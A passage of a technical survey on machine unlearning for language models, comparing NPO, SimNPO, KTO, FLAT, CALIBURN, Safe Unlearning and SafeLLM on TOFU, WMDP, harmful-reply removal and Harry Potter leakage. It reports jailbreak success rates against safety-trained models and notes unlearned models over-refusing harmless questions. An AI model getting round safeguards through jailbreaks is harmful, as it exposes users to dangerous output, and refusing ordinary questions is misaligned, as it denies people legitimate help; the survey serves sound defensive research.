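| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so for a 50-token answer it falls by 50 when the tokens' probabilities drop, on average, to about 37% of their original values. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the weight sooner, and with $\beta = 1$ the weight is down to 0.013 after a fall of only 5. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 however far the log-probability falls, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

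NPO lowers an answer's probability much more slowly than gradient ascent does. If an unweighted step lowers the answer's log-probability by 1, gradient ascent takes 50 steps to lower it by 50 and 100 steps to lower it by 100. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ takes roughly 760 steps for the first 50 and 110,000 for the whole 100. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple two-class model. With gradient ascent, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO it grows like the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes that the examples to forget are nearly perpendicular to one another, which keeps them from interfering, so it supports the intuition about language models but does not prove it. NPO postpones collapse for a very long time, but because a logarithm keeps growing, it has no built-in end point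 either.

If the weight shrinks the gradients from all the bad answers equally, AdamW would partly undo this over a long run, because it rescales its steps. The weight should matter most when it changes the relative influence of different bad answers, or of the bad answers and the normal data. This may be one reason NPO works much better when combined with a loss on normal data.

#### How NPO did on TOFU

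TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the full set, then made it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They tested whether the unlearned model differed statistically from one that never saw those authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while largely preserving utility. With more weight on the loss from ordinary training, this combination passed even at 50% and 90%, with a utility score above 0.55.

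*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 5% task with the same model and gives exact figures, averaged over five runs. Every method in its table except plain gradient ascent also trains on normal data. SimNPO is the paper's variant of NPO.

| Method | Forget quality (p-value) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 |
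| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with normal data | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Adding normal data to gradient ascent preserved average utility almost as well as NPO did, but on questions about real authors, the answers' overlap with the correct ones was 0.59 after ascent and 0.91 after NPO. The methods differed most in forget quality, which tests whether the model resembles a retrained one. Gibberish fails that test because a retrained model doesn't write gibberish. But Yao and colleagues accept gibberish on harmful prompts, so for their purpose NPO's advantage is smaller than the p-values suggest. The gap between 0.79 and 0.99 should carry little weight in any case, because a high p-value means that the test found no evidence of a difference and does not measure how small the difference is.

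After plain gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the first US president with "narr narr narr", whereas after NPO with normal data it named George Washington. When asked about the parents of Ji-Yeon Park, one of the authors it was meant to forget, the NPO model said they were a blacksmith and a midwife. The original answer was an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, this invented answer is worse than no answer.

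### Where the model goes without a target

NPO weights each answer's gradient by a single positive number. This shortens the step without changing its direction, so the squeezing effect still favours the most likely alternatives. That explains both the fluent but invented answer about Park's parents and the near-synonyms that Li and colleagues found after NPO.

Does the model keep moving towards the same replacement throughout training, or does it wander? Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this by working backwards. They let the finished model answer held-out questions and took its answers as the end point. Then they returned to the saved intermediate versions of the model and computed

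$$\delta = \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

the inner product of the gradient of the loss on those final answers and the gradient of the training loss. If $\delta$ is positive, the current update makes the final answers more likely. They trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with NPO on TOFU's 5% task for 70 steps and checked every tenth. The score was positive at each check, so a method that specifies only what to avoid still pulled the model steadily towards particular answers.

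The steadiness does not guarantee quality, because the end point is wherever the model finished, and a model on its way to nonsense could score positive too. The finding also does not carry over to RLHF and DPO, where training includes good answers as well. In DPO, on prompts from a different dataset, the push away from worse answers at first worked against the model's eventual answers and helped only later in training. In PPO it worked against them throughout, which Wang and colleagues interpret as keeping other answers possible. The steady pull is specific to training on negative examples alone, where no other training signal affects the direction.

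### Three other ways to limit the push

#### SimNPO

NPO measures progress against the original model. *Simplicity Prevails*, a paper by Fan and colleagues that three of NPO's four creators worked on, identifies two faults in this approach. First, every answer starts with a weight of about 1, however well the model has memorised it, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent in the first pass over the data and the model loses utility early. Second, NPO distributes its unlearning effort poorly across answers. On the 5% task, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half.

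SimNPO removes the original model from the loss and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

(The full version also has a margin term, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero.) If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, the weight on the gradient is

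$$\frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a very likely answer ($\bar p = 0.9$) gets a weight of 0.95 before the division by length, and an unlikely one ($\bar p = 0.1$) gets 0.18. NPO would give both an initial weight of 1.

On the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, a model scored 48 after SimNPO on knowledge it was meant to retain, compared with 24 after NPO and 67 before unlearning. However, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out a drawback in SimNPO's design, which is that nothing in its loss keeps the model close to the original, and reports a stark loss of utility even with normal data added.

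#### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), is an alignment method. It needs single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and no pairs. Its name refers to prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh losses against gains. For an undesirable answer the loss, as *SLIME* (2026) states it, is

$$\lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(u - z_0)\big)$$

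where $u$ is again the change in log-probability, $z_0$ a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall, and $\lambda_U$ the weight on undesirable examples. The loss lies between 0 and $\lambda_U$, and its slope is proportional to $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$. With $z_0 = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a fall of 50 leaves 2.7% of the initial push, about as strong a brake as NPO's. The two differ when a bad answer has become *more* likely than it was. NPO then pushes up to twice as hard, while KTO's push fades in that direction too.

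KTO normally trains on some good answers as well, but it can work with few. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained with KTO matched or beat its DPO counterpart after the experimenters discarded 90% of the desirable answers, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones. KTO has done less well as an unlearning method. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, it missed the threshold for meaningful forgetting at both 5% and 10%.

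#### FLAT

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data* (2024) proposes FLAT, which uses neither normal data nor a copy of the original model. It pairs each bad answer $y_f$ with a template answer $y_e$, such as a refusal or an irrelevant sentence. *GUARD* (2025) gives the loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{FLAT}} = -g^*\big(P(x, y_e)\big) + f^*\big(g^*(P(x, y_f))\big)$$

$P$ is the average probability the model gives to the answer's tokens. The functions $g^*$ and $f^*$ determine how to balance learning the template against forgetting the bad answer. They come from the $f$-divergence the developer chooses, one of a family of distances between distributions that includes KL.

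Gradient ascent acts on the logarithm of a token's probability, whereas FLAT acts on the probability itself. The slope of $p_b$ with respect to the bad token's score is $p_b(1 - p_b)$, which approaches zero as the token becomes less likely, so FLAT's push against the token fades as long as $f^*$ and $g^*$ have finite slopes near zero. FLAT's template answer is in effect a positive example, although a developer can write one and reuse it thousands of times. The model may overuse such templates. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model using DPO and "I don't know" answers, it said it didn't know who the first US president was.

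### CALIBURN and the price of forgetting

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, replace NPO's fixed comparison with one that changes during training. Where NPO divides by the original model's probability for the whole answer, CALIBURN works token by token and divides by one minus the model's own current probability. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is

$$-\log\left(1 - \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p}{1 - \hat p}\right)\right)$$

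where $\hat p$ equals $p$ but counts as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight on the token's gradient is then

$$\beta \cdot \frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1 - p)^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the weight is 1.98 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1. The update therefore mostly affects tokens that the model still predicts confidently and barely affects unlikely ones. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $p$, and since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the method lowers the token's probability instead of its logarithm, much as FLAT does.

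A model's confidence in a word is an imperfect guide to whether it should be forgotten, because models are also confident about grammar. Yang and colleagues show an example from the Harry Potter books in which words such as "magical" lost more probability than under NPO, but the formula would penalise an equally predictable "of" just as heavily.

They compared the methods on two tasks and used no normal data in either. The first used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and the second measured what a model remembered of Harry Potter. Utility is the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Random guessing scores about 25 on both multiple-choice tests.

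| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU afterwards | Harry Potter (lower is better) | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| FLAT | 25.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 2.3 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent removed everything, including general knowledge. NPO avoided collapse in biology largely by forgetting almost nothing. FLAT collapsed in biology even though its forgetting objective is bounded, but it did much better on Harry Potter. CALIBURN performed best overall but lost seven or eight points of general knowledge. These results come from the CALIBURN paper's own experiments, mostly on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In an ablation on a small set of Harry Potter questions, the token-by-token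 treatment mattered more than the self-calibration in the paper's title. Remembered knowledge was 0.7 with both, 21.2 when a fixed reference model replaced self-calibration, and 35.0 without the token-by-token treatment.

With a KL term on normal data, CALIBURN still erased the Harry Potter knowledge and MMLU stayed at 59.5, while NPO forgot less than before (33.6 instead of 25.2). RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text and also trains on normal data, lowered WMDP biology to 31.9 with MMLU at 57.2, a better trade-off than any objective in the table achieved.

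### Do bounded objectives forget enough?

The NPO result in biology shows how hard it is for an objective that protects the model by shrinking its updates to shrink them at the right point. NPO does so as the probability of one particular answer falls, which is a poor measure of whether the behaviour has stopped. In Yao and colleagues' run, OPT-1.3B was still writing harmful replies when the average loss per token had passed 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO has almost stopped updating the model on a 50-token answer once that loss has risen by 1. The two runs are not directly comparable, since many of gradient ascent's updates go to answers it has already suppressed, but the NPO loss does not account for other harmful answers the model might give.

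Stronger bounded objectives exist, but they cause other problems. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* trains the model to give every token the same score on a bad prompt. The loss then has a definite end point, but a model that reaches it produces random text. *Unlearning That Lasts* proposes JensUn, which uses a bounded distance between distributions. On TOFU's 5% task with a small Llama model, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that JensUn had the lowest score on the data to be forgotten, 0.05 against 0.10 for NPO and 0.12 for SimNPO. On the data to be kept, JensUn's score fell from 0.74 to 0.21, while NPO scored 0.64 and SimNPO 0.69. MMLU scores barely changed for any of them, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed this drop.

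Most of these experiments remove facts or texts, for which a developer can list the questions the model should no longer answer, but no such list exists for harmful behaviour. A developer can limit how strongly training pushes the model away from each answer in the forget set, but still has to read the model's outputs to choose $\beta$, the amount of normal data and when to stop.

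## Removing harmful responses

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues used unlearning to remove harmful replies, which is the use closest to RLHF. The share of harmful replies fell from about half to a few per cent, both on prompts in the forget set and on new ones. Most of the new replies were blank or meaningless, so a reader has to check the scores against the replies themselves.

### Set-up and measures

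Yao and colleagues took the negative examples from the training part of PKU-SafeRLHF and the unseen prompts from its test part. They chose TruthfulQA as normal data because it has the same question-and-answer format. They had found that when the negative and normal data differ in format, the model can learn to react to the format alone, for instance by giving blank answers to anything that looks like a question.

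They used three text-completion models: OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2. They avoided the chat version of Llama 2 because Meta had already aligned it. As a baseline, they trained the same models further on BookCorpus, a collection of fiction, without any negative examples. They then gave each model 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 unseen harmful prompts and 200 normal ones, and took five measurements:

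- The harmful rate is the percentage of replies that a moderation model flags as harmful. This classifier learned from PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so it should judge answers of this kind well.
- Diversity is the share of different tokens in a reply. A reply that repeats one character scores close to zero.
- Fluency is the perplexity of the reply, a measure of how surprising the original model finds its words (lower is better). Some of the values are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity, so they are probably logarithms.
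- The utility reward is the average score that a public reward model gives to answers to TruthfulQA questions.
- Similarity compares those answers with the original model's, using a learned measure of likeness in meaning called BLEURT. It takes the closest match among three samples from each model.

In the table, the gradient ascent rows include the KL loss on normal data and leave out only random mismatch.

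| Model and training | Harmful rate, forget set | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Utility reward | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 53% | -3.599 | -0.778 |
| Trained on fiction | 34.5% | 34.5% | -5.260 | -1.136 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | -3.838 | -1.034 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% | -2.982 | -0.943 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 52.5% | 52.5% | -3.610 | -0.825 |
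| Trained on fiction | 15% | 16% | -5.408 | -1.466 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 4% | -3.281 | -1.004 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 3% | 4% | -2.959 | -1.164 |
| Llama 2, original | 54% | 51.5% | -3.338 | -0.421 |
| Trained on fiction | 51% | 52.5% | -2.936 | -0.436 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | -4.252 | -0.689 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 1% | 3% | -3.438 | -1.319 |

For Llama 2, the harmful rate on the forget set fell from 54% to 2% with gradient ascent, and to 1% with mismatch added. On unseen prompts it fell from 51.5% to 1% and 3%. With 200 prompts, 1% is two replies and 3% is six, so the gap between the two variants could easily be chance, but the fall from about half could not. (RLHF on the same data left OPT-1.3B at 4% on the forget set and 7.5% on unseen prompts.)

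The variants differ clearly only on OPT-1.3B, where 12 of the 200 replies to forget-set prompts were harmful with mismatch, compared with 2 without it. Mismatch may not be the cause, because the run with mismatch also used one-tenth the learning rate.

In the fiction baseline, OPT-2.7B's harmful rate fell from 52.5% to 15% even though the model was trained on no negative examples. In the sample replies, it no longer answers questions but continues them with fragments of dialogue from novels. A low harmful rate can therefore result from a model becoming useless as well as from a targeted change. Llama 2, a stronger model, had almost the same harmful rate after training on fiction, so the drop in its rate after unlearning is better evidence that the negative examples caused the reduction.

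### What the models wrote instead

The preprint by Yao and colleagues includes each model's raw replies to 14 harmful prompts. After gradient ascent, 25 of the 28 replies from the two OPT models contain only whitespace, while 12 of Llama 2's 14 replies consist of or end with the string "textttextttexttt". With mismatch added, 32 of the 42 replies from all three models are blank.

Some of the other responses are the kind the mismatch loss aims for. When asked whom to steal money from, OPT-1.3B gave a grammatical and harmless but false answer, "There isn't anything in the universe as massive as the solar system."

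Diversity and fluency scores were not reliable ways to detect the nonsense. After gradient ascent, Llama 2's replies on the forget set scored 0.953 for diversity, compared with 0.355 for the original model's ordinary sentences. This is probably because "textttextttexttt" contains no spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces counts it as one unique word. Yao and colleagues mark fluency as meaningless when more than 80% of the text repeats a single character, but this output did not meet that threshold.

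Some prompts in the harmful test set are not harmful. In response to one about reducing the risk from lightning, Llama 2 produced its usual string after gradient ascent and whitespace after mismatch. This suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the style of PKU-SafeRLHF's questions. But style alone cannot explain its responses, because after gradient ascent it correctly answered another harmless question from the same set, about the difference between hot and cold cognition.

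In the conference version's sample tables, Yao and colleagues substituted a stock refusal, "I can't assist it," for any text that a gibberish detector flagged. An appendix explains the substitution, but someone who looks only at the samples would conclude that the models had learned to decline. The scores are the same as in the other version.

### How much utility survived

With gradient ascent, Llama 2's reward on normal prompts fell from -3.338 to -4.252, so Yao and colleagues' conclusion that utility stayed at a similar level is generous in this case. Reward scores have no natural unit, but if this reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.914 between two answers means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 71% of the time.

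With mismatch, Llama 2's reward was -3.438, close to the original's, but its similarity score of -1.319 was the lowest of the four Llama 2 models. The original scored -0.421 when its samples were compared with one another, which is roughly the best an unlearned model could do. The answers of the model with mismatch therefore differed a lot from the original's, although the stated goal was to keep them as close as possible.

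For both OPT models, mismatch raised the reward above the original model's, by 0.62 and 0.65. Yao and colleagues attribute this to randomness in sampling. But if chance can shift the average that far, the measure is too noisy to establish that the models kept their utility.

The models may also have scored higher because they learned the style of sentence that suits the test, since the random answers in the mismatch loss and the test questions both came from TruthfulQA. The content of the answers did not improve with the score. When asked what happens if you go out in cold weather with wet hair, the original OPT-1.3B suggested dry shampoo. The unlearned model, whose average reward was higher, replied that "It turns into snow but freezes the trees". The test also covers only the kind of question that the KL loss protected, so it could miss damage on other kinds of question.

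### A stock refusal in place of nonsense

A developer who wants the model to output something better than whitespace can replace the random answers in the mismatch loss with one fixed sentence. Yao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B with "I can't assist it." and retuned the weights of the three losses. The harmful rate was 1% on the forget set and 3% on unseen prompts, the same as with gradient ascent alone. The utility reward was -3.257, between the scores of the other two variants. Diversity rose to 0.864 on the forget set, but any short sentence without repeated words scores well on that measure.

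The result weakens the objection that unlearning leaves users with gibberish. A refusal is close to the ideal reply to a request for help with theft, although it is in effect a positive example, like FLAT's template answers. For the question about lightning, a refusal is as useless as a blank reply.

Yao and colleagues also suggest leaving the training unchanged and filtering the output. A detector replaces any nonsense with the stock sentence. This needs no retuning, but the detector has to check every reply, and it also hides nonsense in replies to normal prompts.

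### Does unlearning some harms reduce others?

The unseen prompts in this experiment came from the same dataset as the forget set. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024; not the group that proposed NPO) tested generalization more carefully, and on models that already had safety training. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark designed to contain distinct requests, trained on a random 100 and held out the rest. For each training request, they obtained a harmful answer from a model without safeguards and a refusal from GPT-4o. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations as normal data.

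Their own method, Safe Unlearning, has the same three parts as the update of Yao and colleagues but a gentler version of each:

$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{NPO}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{refusal}} + L_{\mathrm{normal}}$$

The method replaces gradient ascent with NPO, random mismatch with training on refusals, and the KL loss with ordinary training on normal answers. The experiments compare it with supervised fine-tuning on the refusals alone, DPO, RMU and Circuit Breaker, which pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards a right angle with their original direction.

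The table gives the percentage of held-out requests that produced a harmful answer, first when asked plainly and then with hand-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The training data contained no jailbreaks. The last column is the perplexity of prepared harmful answers to the held-out requests. A high value means the model has become very unlikely to write those answers.

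| Training | Mistral 7B, plain | Mistral 7B, jailbreaks | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | Llama perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data only | 67% | 74.2% | 25% | 67.8% | 1.71 |
| Refusals only | 34% | 27.3% | 17% | 54.3% | 1.74 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 7.7% | 0% | 24.1% | 2.2 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 855,000 |
| RMU | 2% | 14.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 33,700 |
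| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 3.9% | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 589,000 |

Zhang and colleagues call this spread to requests outside the forget set a *ripple effect*. Training on refusals alone made Llama decline somewhat more often, but once it had started a harmful answer, it was as likely as before to continue. Methods that made the harmful answers themselves unlikely held up much better against jailbreaks. DPO is one of these methods when $\beta$ is small, as the arithmetic of NPO would suggest. After Safe Unlearning, the most successful automated jailbreak still worked on 26% of the held-out requests with Mistral and 15% with Llama.

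Unlearning barely reduced general ability on the usual benchmarks. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 67.4, though the model also wrongly refused more harmless prompts. Both supporting losses mattered. Without the refusals, the models answered harmful prompts with repetitive nonsense, much like the models of Yao and colleagues. Without the normal data, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, while its MMLU score fell by only about a point.

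The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Hand-written jailbreaks worked on 43% to 46% of held-out requests before Safe Unlearning and on less than 1% afterwards. All these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

The training requests in the main experiment were a random half of the benchmark, so both halves should contain similar kinds of harm. The results therefore show transfer to new requests more than to new kinds of harm. This is narrower than the paper's title suggests, which is that a model can forget how to build a bomb by unlearning theft.

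### Why the effect spreads

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. They plotted Llama's final internal state after it had read various answers, and found that harmful answers to quite different requests lay close together, apart from harmless ones. In the formula for a small unlearning step, this would correspond to a large similarity factor $K$ between harmful answers.

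Harmful answers also share wording. Many include the same steps, such as using a false identity, and many open with the same eager phrases. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin its reply to one held-out harmful request with "Here" fell from 0.230 to less than one in ten billion. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability fell only from 0.934 to 0.928, so the model could still use the word in a harmless reply.

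Unlearning did more than block such openings. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of each token given the harmful text before it, and found that words deep inside the answers had also become very unlikely, including words for actions that no training answer had mentioned. If unlearning had blocked only the openings, the rest of a harmful answer would have stayed likely once the opening was in place.

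The unlearning was still narrow enough to preserve related knowledge. The researchers wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material, such as how cash machines work or what legal uses a VPN has. Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

The explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is correlational. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can make groups look more separate than they are, and the study did not vary the similarity between harms to see whether transfer changed. One could unlearn a single kind of harm and check whether the effect is weaker on kinds less similar to it.

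The failures fit the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning worked poorly on requests for persuasive articles that deny or distort historical events. Two sets of instructions for the same device overlap heavily, but two dishonest essays can use entirely different arguments, so unlearning one has little effect on the other. They then tested the model on 240 questions from another benchmark, covering 16 categories of risk, using an automated jailbreak. Many of the remaining failures involved bias that no single phrase reveals, or requests whose harm depends on context and policy. A forget set of dangerous instructions therefore offers little protection against subtle discrimination.

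### Editing the layers that produce harmful words

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, tried to remove harmful behaviour without gradient ascent, by changing a few of the model's layers directly. Their method relies on an interpretation of the feed-forward network, a part of each layer in models of this type, as a kind of memory. The network matches its input against stored patterns, called keys, and adds up the outputs attached to them, called values. SafeLLM uses this in three steps:

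1. The model writes a reply, and a score combines an outside classifier's verdict with the model's own judgement of whether the reply is harmful.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the program finds the token that the feed-forward networks promoted most strongly, and the layers whose removal most reduces that token's probability.
3. It changes the output weights of those layers so that the keys behind the harmful token lead to a different output.

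For one layer with output weights $W$, the change $\Delta$ solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \|(W + \Delta)K_h - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta K_c\| \le \theta \|K_c\|$$

where $K_h$ contains the keys for the harmful token, $K_c$ the keys for ordinary text and $V$ the output that the layer should give instead. The condition limits how much the edit may disturb ordinary text, so it does the job that the KL loss does in the method of Yao and colleagues. The solution needs no repeated training steps:

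$$\Delta = (V - WK_h)K_h^\top \left(K_h K_h^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top\right)^{-1}$$

A stricter limit $\theta$ means a larger $\lambda$, which shrinks the edit in the directions that ordinary text uses most.

Li and colleagues drew their training requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful queries, and tested on questions from other collections. On those based on the StrongReject benchmark, the percentage of jailbreaks that worked was:

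| Model | Before | After DPO | After SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79.7% | 21.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 84.1% | 24.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | 90.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |

When asked the same questions plainly, the models had given harmful answers 7% to 10% of the time, and both DPO and SafeLLM reduced this to zero. SafeLLM raised the perplexity of harmless text by only about one point, for example from 15.4 to 16.3 for Vicuna. It had a larger effect on how Llama 2 Chat handled open-ended instructions, lowering its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 93.6% to 89.1%, though DPO lowered it slightly more.

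Like Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that unlearning protected better than training on refusals, and did so on requests outside the training set. However, their GPT-J figures look doubtful unless they tuned the model first. GPT-J is a text-completion model from 2021 without chat training, yet its AlpacaEval win rate before any defence is 92.0%, against 66.6% for Vicuna, a chat model. They also describe the forgetting as irreversible, which a low success rate for jailbreaks cannot establish on its own.

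## Removing copyrighted text

A copyright claim usually concerns particular words, whereas a harmful reply does damage however it is worded. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a publisher can't object if a model mentions that Harry Potter attends a school for wizards, but can object if it reproduces the chapter in which he arrives there. The developer also knows exactly what to remove, because the negative examples are passages from the training data. Yao and colleagues argue that unlearning is especially effective when the developer knows which training samples cause the problem, so it should work particularly well for copyrighted text.

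### The Harry Potter experiment

Yao and colleagues bought an e-book of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 on it to be certain that the text was in the training data. They used these fine-tuned models as the original models. They then split the book into passages to unlearn and passages held back for testing, both of which had been included in the fine-tuning. The normal data came from BookCorpus, the collection of fiction that also supplied the baseline. They ran the same three-loss update for 1,000 batches.

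Each test prompt starts at the beginning of a sentence and runs for 200 characters, often breaking off in the middle of a word. The model continues it, always choosing the most probable token, and a program compares the next 200 characters with the book's. The measure of similarity is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. In its standard form it is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big)\cdot \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

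where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the true text, $c$ is the output's length and $r$ the true text's length. The first factor penalises outputs that are too short.

Yao and colleagues count an output as a leak if its score passes a threshold. They set the threshold at 10% of the average BLEU score of 100,000 sentences sampled from the book, but do not specify what they compared each sentence with. The book has only about 77,000 words, so they must have drawn sentences repeatedly or compared them in pairs. If they paired unrelated sentences, the threshold is a tenth of the overlap expected by chance.

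The leak rate is the percentage of 100 prompts that produce a leak. As before, the gradient ascent rows include the KL loss, and the last two columns measure utility, here on 100 BookCorpus prompts.

| Model and training | Leak rate, unlearned passages | Leak rate, held-back passages | Utility reward | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 15% | 20% | -4.907 | 0.542 |
| Trained on other fiction | 78% | 76% | -5.542 | -0.987 |
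| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | -4.782 | -0.759 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 0% | 0% | -4.883 | -0.643 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 74% | 70% | -5.511 | -0.802 |
| Trained on other fiction | 80% | 71% | -5.472 | -0.740 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | -5.414 | -1.143 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 0% | 0% | -5.491 | -0.910 |
| Llama 2, original | 81% | 81% | -4.657 | -0.268 |
| Trained on other fiction | 81% | 81% | -4.637 | -0.310 |
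| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | -4.664 | -0.435 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 1% | 1% | -4.827 | -0.366 |

For Llama 2, the leak rate fell from 81% to 0% with gradient ascent and to 1% with mismatch added, and the rates on held-back passages were the same. The drop is clear, but zero leaks in 100 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which might matter to an author over a whole book.

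The unlearned models also kept their utility better than in the harmfulness experiment. Their rewards on normal prompts hardly changed, and mismatch brought all three models' completions closer to those of the original models. The 0.542 for OPT-1.3B is the only positive similarity in the table and may be missing a minus sign. The reward model is a poor measure here, though, because it is normally used to score answers to questions, and these prompts are fragments of novels.

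### What the leak rate counts

The OPT-1.3B baseline leaked on 15% of prompts after training on Harry Potter and on 78% after further training on other books, although those books cannot have taught it any more of the text. Yao and colleagues explain that OPT-1.3B was at first too weak to continue the novel and mostly wrote short, unrelated sentences. Training on fiction taught it to write at length, and it then produced longer passages about Harry Potter that were, in their words, "pure hallucinations".

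So the measure counts invented text as leaked text. It also penalises short answers heavily. One prompt breaks off in Dumbledore's remark about the one thing Voldemort cannot understand, and OPT-1.3B finished it with "it is the power of love", which is close to what he says in the book. But that answer has only 6 words, while the next 200 characters of the book have about 35, so BLEU multiplies its score by $e^{1-35/6}$, or 0.008. A long invented answer that shares a few phrases with the book can easily score higher.

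The stronger models also invented text. In one prompt, Dudley is bawling at his mother and the text stops at "I don't want h". In the book, he objects to Harry getting his second bedroom. The original Llama 2 wrote "amburgers! I want pork chops!" None of the sample continuations that Yao and colleagues print for Llama 2 follows the book for more than a few words. Fine-tuning had taught the models the novel's characters and style, but apparently not much of its wording. The original leak rate of 81% therefore means that the model usually wrote something resembling Harry Potter. The experiment provides little evidence about removing a passage that a model has memorised, which is when gradient ascent starts slowly.

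### Forgetting the book or recognising it

All six unlearned models had a diversity score of 0.007 on both kinds of Harry Potter passage, the same score as one token repeated about 140 times. Most of the printed samples are whitespace, quotation marks or full stops. After gradient ascent, OPT-1.3B instead repeated "Harry", which is odd for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The squeezing effect may explain this, since "Harry" is a likely alternative to many of the words that gradient ascent penalised.

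(A footnote to the leak rate, read literally, also counts an output as a leak if one character makes up more than 80% of it. Yao and colleagues can't have applied that rule, or nearly every output of the unlearned models would have been a leak.)

Yao and colleagues take the zero leak rate on held-back passages as evidence that the models can distinguish copyright-related prompts from others. That is fair, but recognising a book is not the same as forgetting it. A model that had forgotten the novel would continue the prompt with some other story. These models behave as though they had learnt a rule to write nothing useful when the prompt looks like Harry Potter. Every held-back passage has the same names and style as the unlearned ones, so such a rule would transfer to them perfectly.

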